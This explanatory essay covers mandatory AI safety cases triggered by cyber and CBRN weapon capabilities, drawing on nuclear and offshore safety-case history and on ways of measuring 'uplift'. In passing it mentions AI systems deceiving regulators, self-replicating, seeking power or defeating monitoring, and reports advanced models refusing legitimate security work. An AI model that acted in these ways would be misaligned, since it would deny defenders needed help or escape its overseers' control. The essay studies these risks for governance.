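# Cyber, CBRN and weapon-acquisition capabilities as triggers for mandatory AI safety cases

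## What a safety case is and how a capability can trigger one

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have to write one, and a regulator examines it before hazardous work begins. Since 2024, researchers have proposed the same practice for companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. In the version that covers weapons and cyberattacks, most models would not need a safety case. A developer would have to write one only once testing had shown that a model could materially help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Researchers call this help "uplift", meaning how much a model raises a person's chance of causing a given harm compared with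 not having it.

### The parts of a safety case

The claim in a safety case is the statement about safety that the operator wants others to accept. The argument consists of the reasons for accepting it, and the evidence consists of the tests, calculations and records that support those reasons. The operator must also list the assumptions that have to hold and describe the setting in which the claim applies.

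Crews on large oil platforms have a temporary refuge, a space where they can shelter from fire and smoke until they leave. Suppose an operator claims that everyone aboard would survive a major fire long enough to escape. It argues that everyone can reach the refuge, and that the refuge stays habitable for longer than a full evacuation takes. Its evidence is fire tests on the walls, calculations of how smoke spreads, and timed drills. It assumes that the lifeboats work and that no more than 200 people are aboard. The setting is this one platform, with its present layout.

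If the operator later raises the crew to 260, the argument may fail even though every test result remains true, because evacuation now takes longer. Safety engineers therefore revise a safety case for as long as the system runs. Barrell, who then headed Britain's offshore safety regulator, described the work as "a process of continuing review" in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992). He also left the choice of refuge to each operator, who then had to show that it was adequate for that installation.

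### Windscale, Piper Alpha and the burden of proof

Accidents did much to shape the use of safety cases. A 1957 fire in a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and a new inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965, in the nuclear industry.

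The argument has to come early because late objections can be expensive. In the early 1970s, the inspectorate stopped construction of reactors at Hartlepool because one inspector was unhappy with the boiler design. The redesign took nearly 18 months and cost the national utility, the Central Electricity Generating Board, a great deal of money. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the preliminary safety report, which an operator submits before construction, arose from the Board's fear of more such demands late in a project. The present regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), attaches conditions to each nuclear site licence. One of them, as ONR's *Safety cases* explains to inspectors, requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

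The offshore oil industry began using safety cases after 6 July 1988, when an explosion and the fires it started destroyed the North Sea platform Piper Alpha and killed 167 men. The government appointed a judge, Lord Cullen, to hold a public inquiry, and the Energy Secretary, John Wakeham, presented his findings to Parliament (Hansard, 1990). Government inspectors had regularly visited Piper Alpha and found deficiencies, and the state had successfully prosecuted the operator, Occidental, for some of them. Cullen nevertheless found significant flaws in Occidental's safety management, and he thought the inspection system paid too little attention to it.

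Cullen made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that the law should require each operator to submit a safety case for each of its installations. The government accepted all 106 and made regulations in 1992. After a transitional period that ended on 30 November 1995, no installation could lawfully operate on the UK continental shelf unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, had accepted its safety case.

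This change made companies responsible for demonstrating that their operations were safe. Under prescriptive rules, a company could claim safety by meeting the regulator's technical requirements, and inspectors were largely responsible for finding what was wrong. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), which reviews six British industries, describes a newer approach in which the regulator sets goals and operators must demonstrate that they have met them. A platform whose operator makes no convincing argument stays shut, even if nobody has shown it to be dangerous. Barrell contrasted this with the reports that onshore chemical plants were then filing, which only had to give certain information. Operators had to reduce risks to the lowest level "reasonably practicable", rather than to zero, and could weigh the cost of a measure against the danger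 it removed, but "the burden of proof remains with the duty-holder", meaning the company.

Early evidence was favourable, but it came from the regulator. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) put the industry's compliance costs at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion up to the end of 1995 and reported a substantial reduction in risk. The risk estimate relied on calculations in a limited number of companies' safety cases, which is weaker evidence than a fall in deaths. Independent researchers surveyed 21 companies for HSE. Nine acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management, while ten of the other twelve named the Cullen report as the main influence. This makes the effect of the legal duty hard to separate from the shock of the disaster. Some managers already complained of paperwork, and that complaint has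 lasted. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced shorter guidance meant to make safety cases documents that operators actually use again.

### System cards, benchmarks, audits and licences

AI companies already publish some documents that resemble safety cases. A system card is a report that a developer issues with a new model, describing the tests it ran, the results and the protections it added. A benchmark report gives the model's score on a fixed set of tasks. Neither has to include an argument that the model is safe. A high score on a set of hacking problems doesn't show whether a criminal could use the model to shut down a hospital, or how much risk of that would be acceptable. *After Mythos*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), similarly argues that a safety case requires a developer to present evidence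 for specific claims and admit what remains uncertain, which system cards alone do not. Many system cards imply that the model is too weak to be dangerous, but in a safety case the developer would have to spell out that reasoning.

An audit checks whether an organisation's arrangements work. Auditors may examine a safety case, but the company remains responsible for the argument. A licence is a permission, and regulators can grant one before the full argument exists. According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), an applicant can obtain a nuclear site licence once it has shown that the site is suitable and that its organisation is competent to manage safety there. It needs the pre-construction safety report only later, to justify starting the construction work on which nuclear safety depends.

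### How the idea reached AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as the most advanced ones available. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Many developers keep the weights on their own machines and let customers send requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API). This lets the developer safeguard the model by training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, watching for suspicious accounts and limiting who gets access.

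In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, and anyone can download, run and modify the model. The developer can no longer monitor its use or recall it, filters on the developer's servers no longer apply, and users can retrain the model to undo its refusals. The same model may therefore be acceptably safe when hosted by the developer but not when its weights are public, much as the refuge was adequate for 200 people but not for 260.

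*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., March 2024) applied the method to advanced AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., October 2024) described how companies and governments might use it to make decisions. In this account, the developer writes the safety case, a separate team or outside body reviews it, and the result goes to whoever decides on release. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until someone has argued convincingly that it is safe.

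Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for a hypothetical model that anyone with a free online account could use. The developer commits to showing that the yearly probability of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. It argues that the model lacks the abilities to cause such an event, citing capability tests, expert judgement and attempts by outsiders to draw out harmful behaviour. It also allows for a year of expected improvement in how people use the model. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case. The sketch shows only the form of the argument. Buhl and colleagues did not claim that such a case would be sound, and nobody can reliably measure a probability that small for an AI model.

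Specialists in older industries doubt that AI researchers have borrowed enough from them. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that tests are one step among many. They find that AI safety cases mostly begin with a finished model and argue that it is safe because no one has found anything wrong with it. The criticism is fair for much of the literature, but less so for Buhl and colleagues, who recommend drafting the safety case during training and updating it after release.

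### The capabilities in question

Offensive cyber capability is an AI model's ability, alone or with a human, to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems or to run attacks on them. Defenders need much the same skill. In spring 2026, Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos model was unusually good at discovering unknown software flaws. It withheld the model from the public and, as ARI recounts, worked with dozens of organisations to find and repair such flaws in widely used software.

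The term CBRN covers four kinds of weapon. A chemical weapon injures or kills through the toxic effect of a substance. A biological weapon uses a microbe or virus, or a toxin from a living thing, and some of these cause diseases that pass from person to person. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A nuclear weapon gets its explosive force from splitting or fusing atoms. CBRN also describes model abilities that could help someone obtain such weapons.

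Weapon acquisition means every step from intent to a usable weapon, including planning, materials, production and delivery. A model may help a lot with one step and hardly at all with the next, so a high score on biology questions does not by itself show that the model would help someone acquire a weapon.

### The trigger as a conditional duty

A trigger is a finding that a model has a particular capability, which obliges its developer to produce a safety case before taking a specified step. For example, if tests show that a model could materially help a person with little training obtain a biological weapon, the developer must show that its safeguards keep the remaining risk acceptable before it opens the model to the public. The same duty could apply before the developer publishes the model's weights or lets its own staff use the model.

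Several developers have voluntarily adopted rules of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls them "if-then commitments" and finds that they commonly call for a capability test first and, once protections are in place, either an analysis of the remaining risk or a safety case. Amazon's policy, for instance, covers both CBRN weapons proliferation and offensive cyber operations.

Two releases in April 2026 illustrate that a capability triggers a company's safety protocol only if the company has written down a threshold for it. OpenAI judged that its model GPT-5.5 had reached the level its policy calls High. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced safeguards, started a Trusted Access programme and published its results. That same month, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which completed one of the cyber exercises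 in 6 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The stronger result triggered no protocol because Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, though Anthropic voluntarily restricted the model.

The industrial regimes have no trigger of this kind. Every offshore installation needs a safety case, because every one handles dangerous material or houses people who do. Even there, one manager in the HSE survey resented the blanket rule because it meant writing separate safety cases for installations of identical design. AI models vary far more in the danger they pose, and a full safety case for a model that can do little harm would take up scarce reviewers' time for little gain. Lawmakers can also sort models by the computing power used to train them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act does this by presuming systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. A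 developer can calculate that figure without testing the model, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

A capability trigger has its own drawbacks. Testers need a model to test, so developers tend to owe a safety case only after they have made the design and training choices that Feakins and colleagues most want them to justify. The trigger also removes part of the burden of proof that Cullen's reform had placed on the operator, because a model is presumed safe enough until somebody finds the dangerous capability. A model can pass because the test was poor as easily as because it lacks the capability. One remedy would be to ask every frontier developer for a short safety case defending its choice of thresholds and the tests it ran, and to ask for the longer argument about safeguards only when a model crosses a threshold.

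## Why these capabilities and not others

A capability trigger that covered every misuse of AI, including fraud, propaganda and harassment, would apply to every model, so whoever writes one has to choose which capabilities to include. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation research organisation METR, compares the voluntary safety policies of twelve developers. Eleven of the policies cover biological weapons in some form, ten cover cyberattack, six cover radiological and nuclear weapons, and only two cover large-scale manipulation of people.

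### The criteria

A capability is a strong candidate to trigger a mandatory safety case if it could cause very severe harm and would enable many more people to cause that harm. It is a stronger candidate if the harm would happen quickly, would be hard to undo and would meet weak defences. There must also be a plausible path from the model to the harm.

Two documents set out such criteria in detail. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five that a capability must meet before the company tracks it closely and prepares safeguards. The second is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. Its criteria for identifying "systemic risks" appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

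| Criterion | OpenAI's framework | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Significant impact on the EU market |
| More people able to cause the harm | Impossible for that attacker, at that scale or cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021 | A small number of actors could cause disproportionate harm |
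| Speed and irreversibility | Immediate harm, or harm with no feasible remedy | Harm that could outpace countermeasures, or that takes extraordinary effort to reverse |
| Weakness of defence | No separate criterion | The balance between offence and defence, as one possible source of risk |
| Path from model to harm | An identifiable causal path, and tests that closely track it | A risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models |

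A capability has to meet all five of OpenAI's criteria. Under the Code, a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact and be able to spread at scale through the products built on a model. The Code's other characteristics count in favour of including a risk but are not required. The Code also lists four risks that every signatory must consider: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

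The severity threshold matters as much as the choice of criteria. OpenAI has since published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how it complies with Californian and European law. Under it, a risk is systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. A chemical attack that killed 100 people would meet that threshold but fall far short of the earlier one. The five criteria may also change, because OpenAI began rewriting the older framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

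### Biological, chemical and radiological weapons

Biological weapons meet every criterion. A disease that passes from person to person can keep killing long after the attack ends, so the harm doesn't depend on how much material the attacker made. OpenAI estimates that a new, deadly and easily transmitted threat could kill millions of people, with few safeguards available to society. Defence is slow because doctors must first notice an outbreak and identify its cause. COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorisations, which was exceptionally fast. Much of the equipment needed to make a biological weapon is common in ordinary laboratories, so a lack of skill is a larger part of what holds attackers back, and a model might supply that skill.

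This argument applies most strongly to contagious diseases. A toxin, or a microbe that doesn't spread from person to person, harms only those the attacker exposes.

Chemical weapons are limited in the same way. The substance doesn't reproduce, so an attacker must make and spread more of it to harm more people, and the danger usually fades as it disperses or responders clean it up. The 1995 Tokyo subway attack killed at least 13 people and sent thousands to hospital, but the harm did not spread beyond those exposed. For this reason, OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as the indicator for both biological and chemical capability. This saves effort, but the tests could miss a model that is strong in chemistry and weak in biology.

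A radiological weapon would also do mostly local harm. Contamination can close a district for a long time, so the economic damage may be large even if few people die. An attacker's main difficulty is obtaining radioactive material, and a model's advice does little to help with that. On severity alone, the case for listing radiological weapons is weaker than their inclusion in "CBRN" suggests.

### Nuclear weapons

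Nuclear weapons rank at or near the top for severity, speed and irreversibility, and no defence reliably stops them. It is doubtful whether they meet another criterion, a path from model to harm. OpenAI points out that basic information on weapon design is already public, while the expertise needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified. A builder also needs specialised equipment and fissile material, the special uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion, and instructions cannot replace these.

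In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from the list it tracks closely to a list of research subjects. The developers that kept them on their lists also have a reasonable case, because information is more useful to a government that already has reactors, factories and engineers than to terrorists. A model that shortened such a government's weapons programme by several years could do great harm even if it didn't help terrorists.

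Secrecy also complicates safety cases. OpenAI says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. To argue that its model gives no serious help with nuclear weapons, a developer would need evidence that it may not lawfully possess, so a government would have to run at least some of the tests.

### Cyberattack and cyber defence

Cyberattacks happen every day, whereas attacks with CBRN weapons are rare. Most cyberattacks cause financial loss or disruption, and only an attack on something like a power grid or a military system would compare with a serious biological attack. Cyber capability qualifies as a trigger mainly because an attacker can copy software at almost no cost and aim it at thousands of targets at once. It also qualifies because a model with the right tools can carry out the attack itself, while in biology a person would normally still have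 to do the laboratory work.

Defenders are better placed in cybersecurity than in biology. A software company that repairs a flaw protects every customer who installs the update, and an organisation with good backups can often recover from an attack. But old equipment in hospitals and factories may go unrepaired for years. OpenAI is concerned that automation could upset the present balance between attack and defence by greatly increasing the number of attacks.

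The most important difference is that defenders need the same ability as attackers, because both must find a flaw before they can repair or exploit it. Anthropic used its Mythos model for repair, and some of the flaws the model found had survived decades of review. According to ARI, Anthropic's chief science officer said that this skill came from a general improvement in the model rather than specialised training. This suggests that developers can't easily build a better programming assistant without also making it better at hacking.

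Restrictions therefore hinder security work as well as inconveniencing users. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as its first model at the Critical level of cyber capability, the highest in its framework. OpenAI acknowledged that limits on the model would also block some legitimate work to fix security weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Many defenders had already met high refusal rates from advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI responded by offering vetted defenders a more permissive version of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

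OpenAI argues that defenders have a short period in which to close gaps before attackers find them. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical help. OpenAI sells the models, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. The argument also assumes that organisations can repair flaws as fast as models find them. But ARI expects rival developers and open-weight models to catch up soon, so withholding a model would not preserve the old balance between attackers and defenders for long.

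This supports a different kind of cyber trigger, one whose safety case should compare the harm from release with the harm from leaving defenders without the tool. That safety case may justify giving the model to defenders before releasing it to the public. Biological models have benefits too, and the Code calls for developers to reduce biological risk without unduly weakening useful medical abilities. But a vaccine takes months to reach people, so early access to a biological model gives defenders less immediate protection.

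### Weapon acquisition by novices, groups and states

Some kinds of help, such as planning a long project, organising purchases or avoiding attention, are useful for any weapon, and a test of biology or chemistry questions might miss a model's ability to provide them. The Code allows for this by including CBRN "and other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities" in its list of dangerous capabilities. Proliferation means the spread of weapons to states or groups that do not have them. The Code's description of CBRN risk also covers the whole path from design and acquisition to distribution and use.

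How much a model's help matters depends on who receives it. A lone novice lacks knowledge, practical skill and usually money. Help for novices could greatly increase the number of people able to attack, most likely with a weapon that others have already made. The term "novice" needs a definition, since OpenAI uses it for anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which excludes most of the public.

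An organised group may already have money, premises and some trained members. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect behind the Tokyo attack, had all of these. Such a group would gain more from help with troubleshooting than from textbook explanations. A state has its own experts, so a model would matter only if it sped up their work or helped them make something new. Few states would want that help, but those that did could cause the most harm.

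Several policies in METR's comparison distinguished between users by skill and resources. Anthropic's had one level for help to people with basic technical backgrounds and another for help to moderately resourced state programmes. Meta's separated small cells of low or moderate skill from well-resourced groups of experts. A single finding that a model "helps with biological weapons" would hide these differences. The safeguards needed also depend on the user, since refusals and account checks may stop a novice, but a state might try to steal the model's weights.

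### The Beijing red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Chinese and Western scientists. At a meeting in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, 24 experts signed a statement proposing red lines, limits that no AI system should cross. *AI Safety in China #13* lists the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying among the signatories.

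Two of the five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concern weapons and cyberattacks. One is that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. The other is that no system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The remaining three cover systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, or deceive their designers or regulators.

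The wording leaves gaps. For nuclear weapons it mentions only design, the step for which the most information is already available. The biological and chemical weapons conventions also ban production and stockpiling, so the line covers more for those weapons. The cyber line applies only to a system that can attack by itself, so a model that made a human hacker ten times as effective would not cross it.

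The statement places the burden of proof on developers, who should "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* specified that developers must demonstrate this to domestic authorities. At the fifth session, in London, participants called on states to recognise a common threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. The signatories do not bind their governments, but the agreement suggests that experts from rival countries can agree on these two dangers.

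### Hard cases

Conventional explosives are not on METR's list of the threats that company policies cover, or among the Code's four named risks. Severity alone can't explain the omission, since the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 killed 168 people, well above the 50 deaths in OpenAI's newer document. But the bombers needed no AI, and the direct harm from a bomb ends soon after the blast. A model would have to make such attacks much easier or much larger to meet OpenAI's requirement that the danger be new. Developers can still train models to refuse requests for bomb-making help without having to write a safety case.

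Delivery is part of weapon acquisition, so a drone that carried a CBRN weapon would already fall under that trigger. Weapons that choose their own targets are a separate issue. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists them among ideas that won notable support from participants but not full consensus. Governments are negotiating over these weapons in a United Nations expert group, and SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence and international security* describes their continuing disagreement about which types to prohibit. Those talks concern how armed forces use weapons, while a capability trigger concerns what a general-purpose model lets its users do. If a model let a few people build and direct a large swarm of armed drones, there would be a good case for adding drones to the triggers.

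The Code, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA all include **large-scale manipulation**. Under the Code, the risk is that models could distort the beliefs of whole populations or of powerful decision-makers, and so undermine democracy and fundamental rights. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, saying that it did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the remedies lay with society as a whole. The harm builds up over time, and it is hard to tell how much one model changed people's opinions. OpenAI's newer document includes manipulation again, though the company calls its approach exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

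**Automated AI research.** Six of the twelve policies cover models that can do the work of AI researchers because such models could speed up the arrival of every other dangerous capability. OpenAI fears progress so fast that its oversight methods could no longer identify new risks in time. These models would cause harm less directly than a weapon, but faster progress would make a safety case written for today's model go out of date much sooner.

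**Loss of control** is the danger that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down a model. The Code includes it, and three of the Beijing red lines address it. It can happen without a malicious user, so checking customers' identities does not help, and the safety case needs different evidence about the model's behaviour and the developer's control over it. It also overlaps with cyberattack. OpenAI notes that a model able to act alone for long periods and break through technical barriers could defeat the monitoring that its other safeguards depend on. A cyber trigger should therefore cover the developer's internal use as well as public release.

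### Drama and ease of testing

Critics can object that these lists favour harms that are dramatic or easy to test. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also warns of disinformation, mass unemployment and systematic human rights violations, none of which would happen as a single disaster. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the European Commissioner responsible for technology while the Code was still in draft, made a similar objection on legal grounds. It argued that the AI Act already treats risks from the most advanced models as significant, including risks to fundamental rights, so the Code did not need to narrow them further by severity.

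OpenAI's requirement that a capability be measurable and its treatment of persuasion both give the objection some force. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion when OpenAI stopped testing for it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's earlier policy ruled out releasing a model that presented more than a medium risk. Dropping persuasion therefore removed a category that could have blocked a later release.

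OpenAI dropped persuasion even though it had a way to grade it, which suggests that ease of testing doesn't decide everything. The company also took nuclear weapons off its main list while adding automated AI research, so how dramatic a threat seems doesn't explain the choices either. A better reason for choosing these capabilities is that a safety case has to rest on evidence. If nobody can say what test result would trigger the duty to make one, a developer can't know when the duty applies and a regulator can't enforce it. Severe and irreversible harms also especially need to be examined before release, because society can't correct its mistakes afterwards. For slower harms, such as job losses, governments can watch what happens and change the law.

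This reply justifies using different tools for different harms, but it doesn't show that hard-to-measure harms are small. Under the Code, developers choose the risks first and must then define measurable levels for each, which pushes them to develop tests where none exist. That order is better for a legal trigger than OpenAI's. Nuclear capability is hard to test mainly because the knowledge needed is secret, and a government laboratory with cleared staff could do work that a company can't.

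## What uplift means

The weapons and cyber triggers both depend on judging whether a model "materially" helps an attacker. Testers can try to measure that help with a formula for uplift.

### Difference and ratio

Uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the baseline)

P stands for probability, and the baseline is the set of tools and knowledge that the person would have anyway. The figure means little unless it refers to a specific actor, task and period. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes Anthropic's policy at the time, which gives a full specification. The actor had a basic scientific background, funding and up to one year to obtain, produce or deploy a CBRN weapon. The policy compared full access to the model with the online resources available in 2023.

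Suppose a small group has a 1% chance of completing some harmful project within a year using search engines and textbooks, and a 3% chance if it also has the model. The uplift is two percentage points. Researchers often give the ratio instead, which here is three.

Measuring uplift as a ratio can make a trivial change look alarming. A rise in the chance of success from one in a million to one in 100,000 is tenfold, while a rise from 40% to 80% is only twofold. The ratio is also undefined if nobody succeeds without the model, as often happens in small trials. Measuring uplift as a difference can make a serious change look negligible, because a rise of 0.2 percentage points sounds small even when each success would kill thousands of people. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that Anthropic had set a doubling of test scores in its own trials as a warning signal, but a plan that scores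 twice as high isn't necessarily twice as likely to work.

### From uplift to expected harm

Established safety standards define risk by both the probability and the severity of harm to people, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out. Uplift covers only part of the probability. To get from uplift to harm, an analyst also needs the number of attempts and the damage from each success:

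Expected added harm = attempts × change in success probability × harm per success

The two invented cases below have exactly the same uplift.

| | Weapon attacks | Online fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 20 | 100,000 |
| Success without and with the model | 0.1% and 0.3% | 2.0% and 2.2% |
| Uplift | 0.2 percentage points | 0.2 percentage points |
| Ratio | 3 | 1.1 |
| Extra successes per year | 0.04 | 200 |
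| Harm per success | 10,000 deaths | $50,000 |
| Expected added harm per year | 400 deaths | $10 million |

The 400 deaths are an annual average. The model would cause none in most years and 10,000 about once every 25 years. The fraud losses would be steady, so a government could measure them and respond. To compare the two harms in dollars, an analyst must put a price on a life. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) equates 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion. At that rate, the weapon attacks would cost about $3.3 billion a year, more than 300 times as much as the fraud.

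The short formula assumes that the number of attempts and the harm per success stay constant, but a model may change those too. In that case the analyst has to multiply all three terms, once with the model and once without it, and take the difference. If automation let the fraudsters make 200,000 attempts a year instead of 100,000, successes would rise from 2,000 to 4,400, and the added loss would be $120 million rather than $10 million. For cyberattacks, a test that measures only the chance of success per attempt can therefore miss most of the added harm. The number of attempts may matter less for terrorism. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges that the spread of AI capabilities is highly likely to raise the success rate of catastrophic terrorism but unlikely to raise the number of attempts.

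The formula also leaves out the help that AI gives defenders. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies it to cyberattacks with that help set at zero, and states that the result is therefore an upper bound.

### Capability, information and danger

Capability is what a model can do on a task, whether or not it helps anyone. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much capability and uplift can differ. Beam, an open-weight model, scored 61% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about human pathogens, where a score of 31% beats the median expert. But when ten people without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan with Beam's help, nine scored zero. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice a wrong answer.

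Access to information is even weaker evidence of uplift. A model that explains something already in an encyclopedia saves the user some searching, but it raises the chance of success only if the searching was what held them back. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that informational help alone may not enable anyone to meet practical requirements, such as access to a laboratory.

Danger is the total risk, including any that would exist without the model. If attackers already had an excellent chance of success, a new model might add nothing, and the world would still be very dangerous. A model that acts by itself can also be dangerous without helping anybody in the ordinary sense. If a person launches an automated cyberattack, uplift can still be defined by comparing that person's chance of success with and without the model. Uplift is the wrong measure when a model causes harm that nobody intended,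 because there is no actor whose chances can be compared.

### Novices, experts and time

Enabling novices mainly increases the number of people who could attack, while extending what experts can do mainly increases the harm from each attack. Righetti's estimates show how much the size of each group matters. He considers lone attackers who try to start an epidemic, and asks what would happen if AI taught laboratory skills and helped to plan the attack. The share of people able to make a virus in a laboratory would rise as follows:

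- from 20% to 40% among about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology
- from 1% to 11% among about 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics
- from 0.1% to 1% among about 200 million others

The biologists gain the most in percentage points but the least as a ratio. They make up only about 30,000 of the newly capable people, compared with about 2 million science graduates and 1.8 million others. These figures include people whom the police or other defences would stop. The number of capable people rises roughly tenfold, but Righetti's estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, partly because he assumes that people without the doctorate are much less likely to try.

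He converts this into an increase from 2,000 to 14,000 expected deaths a year. The 90% range for the higher figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimate was 8,000. A range this wide can't support a precise legal limit, but the calculation shows which assumptions matter most. One of them is how willing newly capable people are to attack, which no test of an AI model can measure.

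*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that states and well-equipped groups may get less relative uplift than a lone actor, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms once they combine it with specialists, private data and automated laboratories. It also identifies insiders as a separate risk because they can bypass checks that would stop an outsider. It recommends reporting uplift separately for each group of users. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers fully agree only on the need to measure help for people with little skill, and they haven't defined how much help counts as "significant".

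Speeding up a project is different from making it more likely to succeed, but it can have that effect when time is limited. Suppose a project takes 24 months without a model and 14 with it. A group whose money runs out after 18 months could finish only with the model. A government willing to wait ten years would finish either way, so its uplift over ten years is zero, although it would have the weapon ten months sooner. The definition of uplift therefore has to specify a time period. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) treats the chance of success as a function of the time an attacker invests. For simplicity, it assumes that the model affects risk only through that time. This leaves out attackers who could never have finished without the model.

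### Bottlenecks

Because an attacker has to complete every step to a weapon, the overall chance of success is the chance of completing the first step, multiplied by the chance of completing the second once the first is done, and so on. Take an invented attacker with these chances:

| Step | Chance of completing it |
|---|---|
| Planning | 50% |
| Materials | 10% |
| Production | 2% |
| Delivery | 20% |
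| All four | 0.02% |

A model that made planning certain to succeed would double the overall chance, but only to 0.04%. A model that made production certain to succeed would raise the overall chance to 1%, fifty times the original figure. Production is the bottleneck, the step that holds the attacker back most. If the attacker had no chance of completing production, the overall chance would stay at zero even with help on planning.

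Biology questions mostly test knowledge useful for planning and design, so a high score may mean little if the hardest steps are physical. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives two reasons not to rely too heavily on this argument. First, some steps can be completed in more than one way, so an analyst who counts only one route will underestimate the risk. If an attacker has two independent routes to the materials, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%. Second, the physical barriers are weakening as design software and laboratory automation turn some of them into information problems.

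*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a widely used test of hazardous knowledge, also argues that some knowledge helps people get past shortages of equipment and supplies. A model can therefore ease a physical bottleneck by providing that knowledge. Knowing about more dangerous threats can also increase the harm from each success, even if the chance of success stays the same. Knowledge tests still do not measure uplift, but these arguments mean that a developer who relies on a bottleneck should name it, give evidence for it and say what would remove it.

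### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The most often cited bottleneck in biology is tacit knowledge, or skill that is hard to write down. The term owes much to the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued that science depends on learned practices as well as explicit methods. A cook who can tell by touch when dough is ready has tacit knowledge, and a recipe conveys little of it. If making a biological weapon requires years of such practice, a chatbot can give a beginner only limited help.

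Brent and McKelvey dispute this premise in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation RAND, arguing that what people call tacit knowledge breaks down into smaller parts that a model can put into words. Their main historical example is the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who had no scientific training but taught himself enough from online sources to build a bomb. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher's account of the paper, stresses that Breivik did not only follow instructions but also had to solve unexpected problems repeatedly. Brent and McKelvey also asked three 2024 models about a demanding laboratory task with a virus, and found that all three gave accurate guidance.

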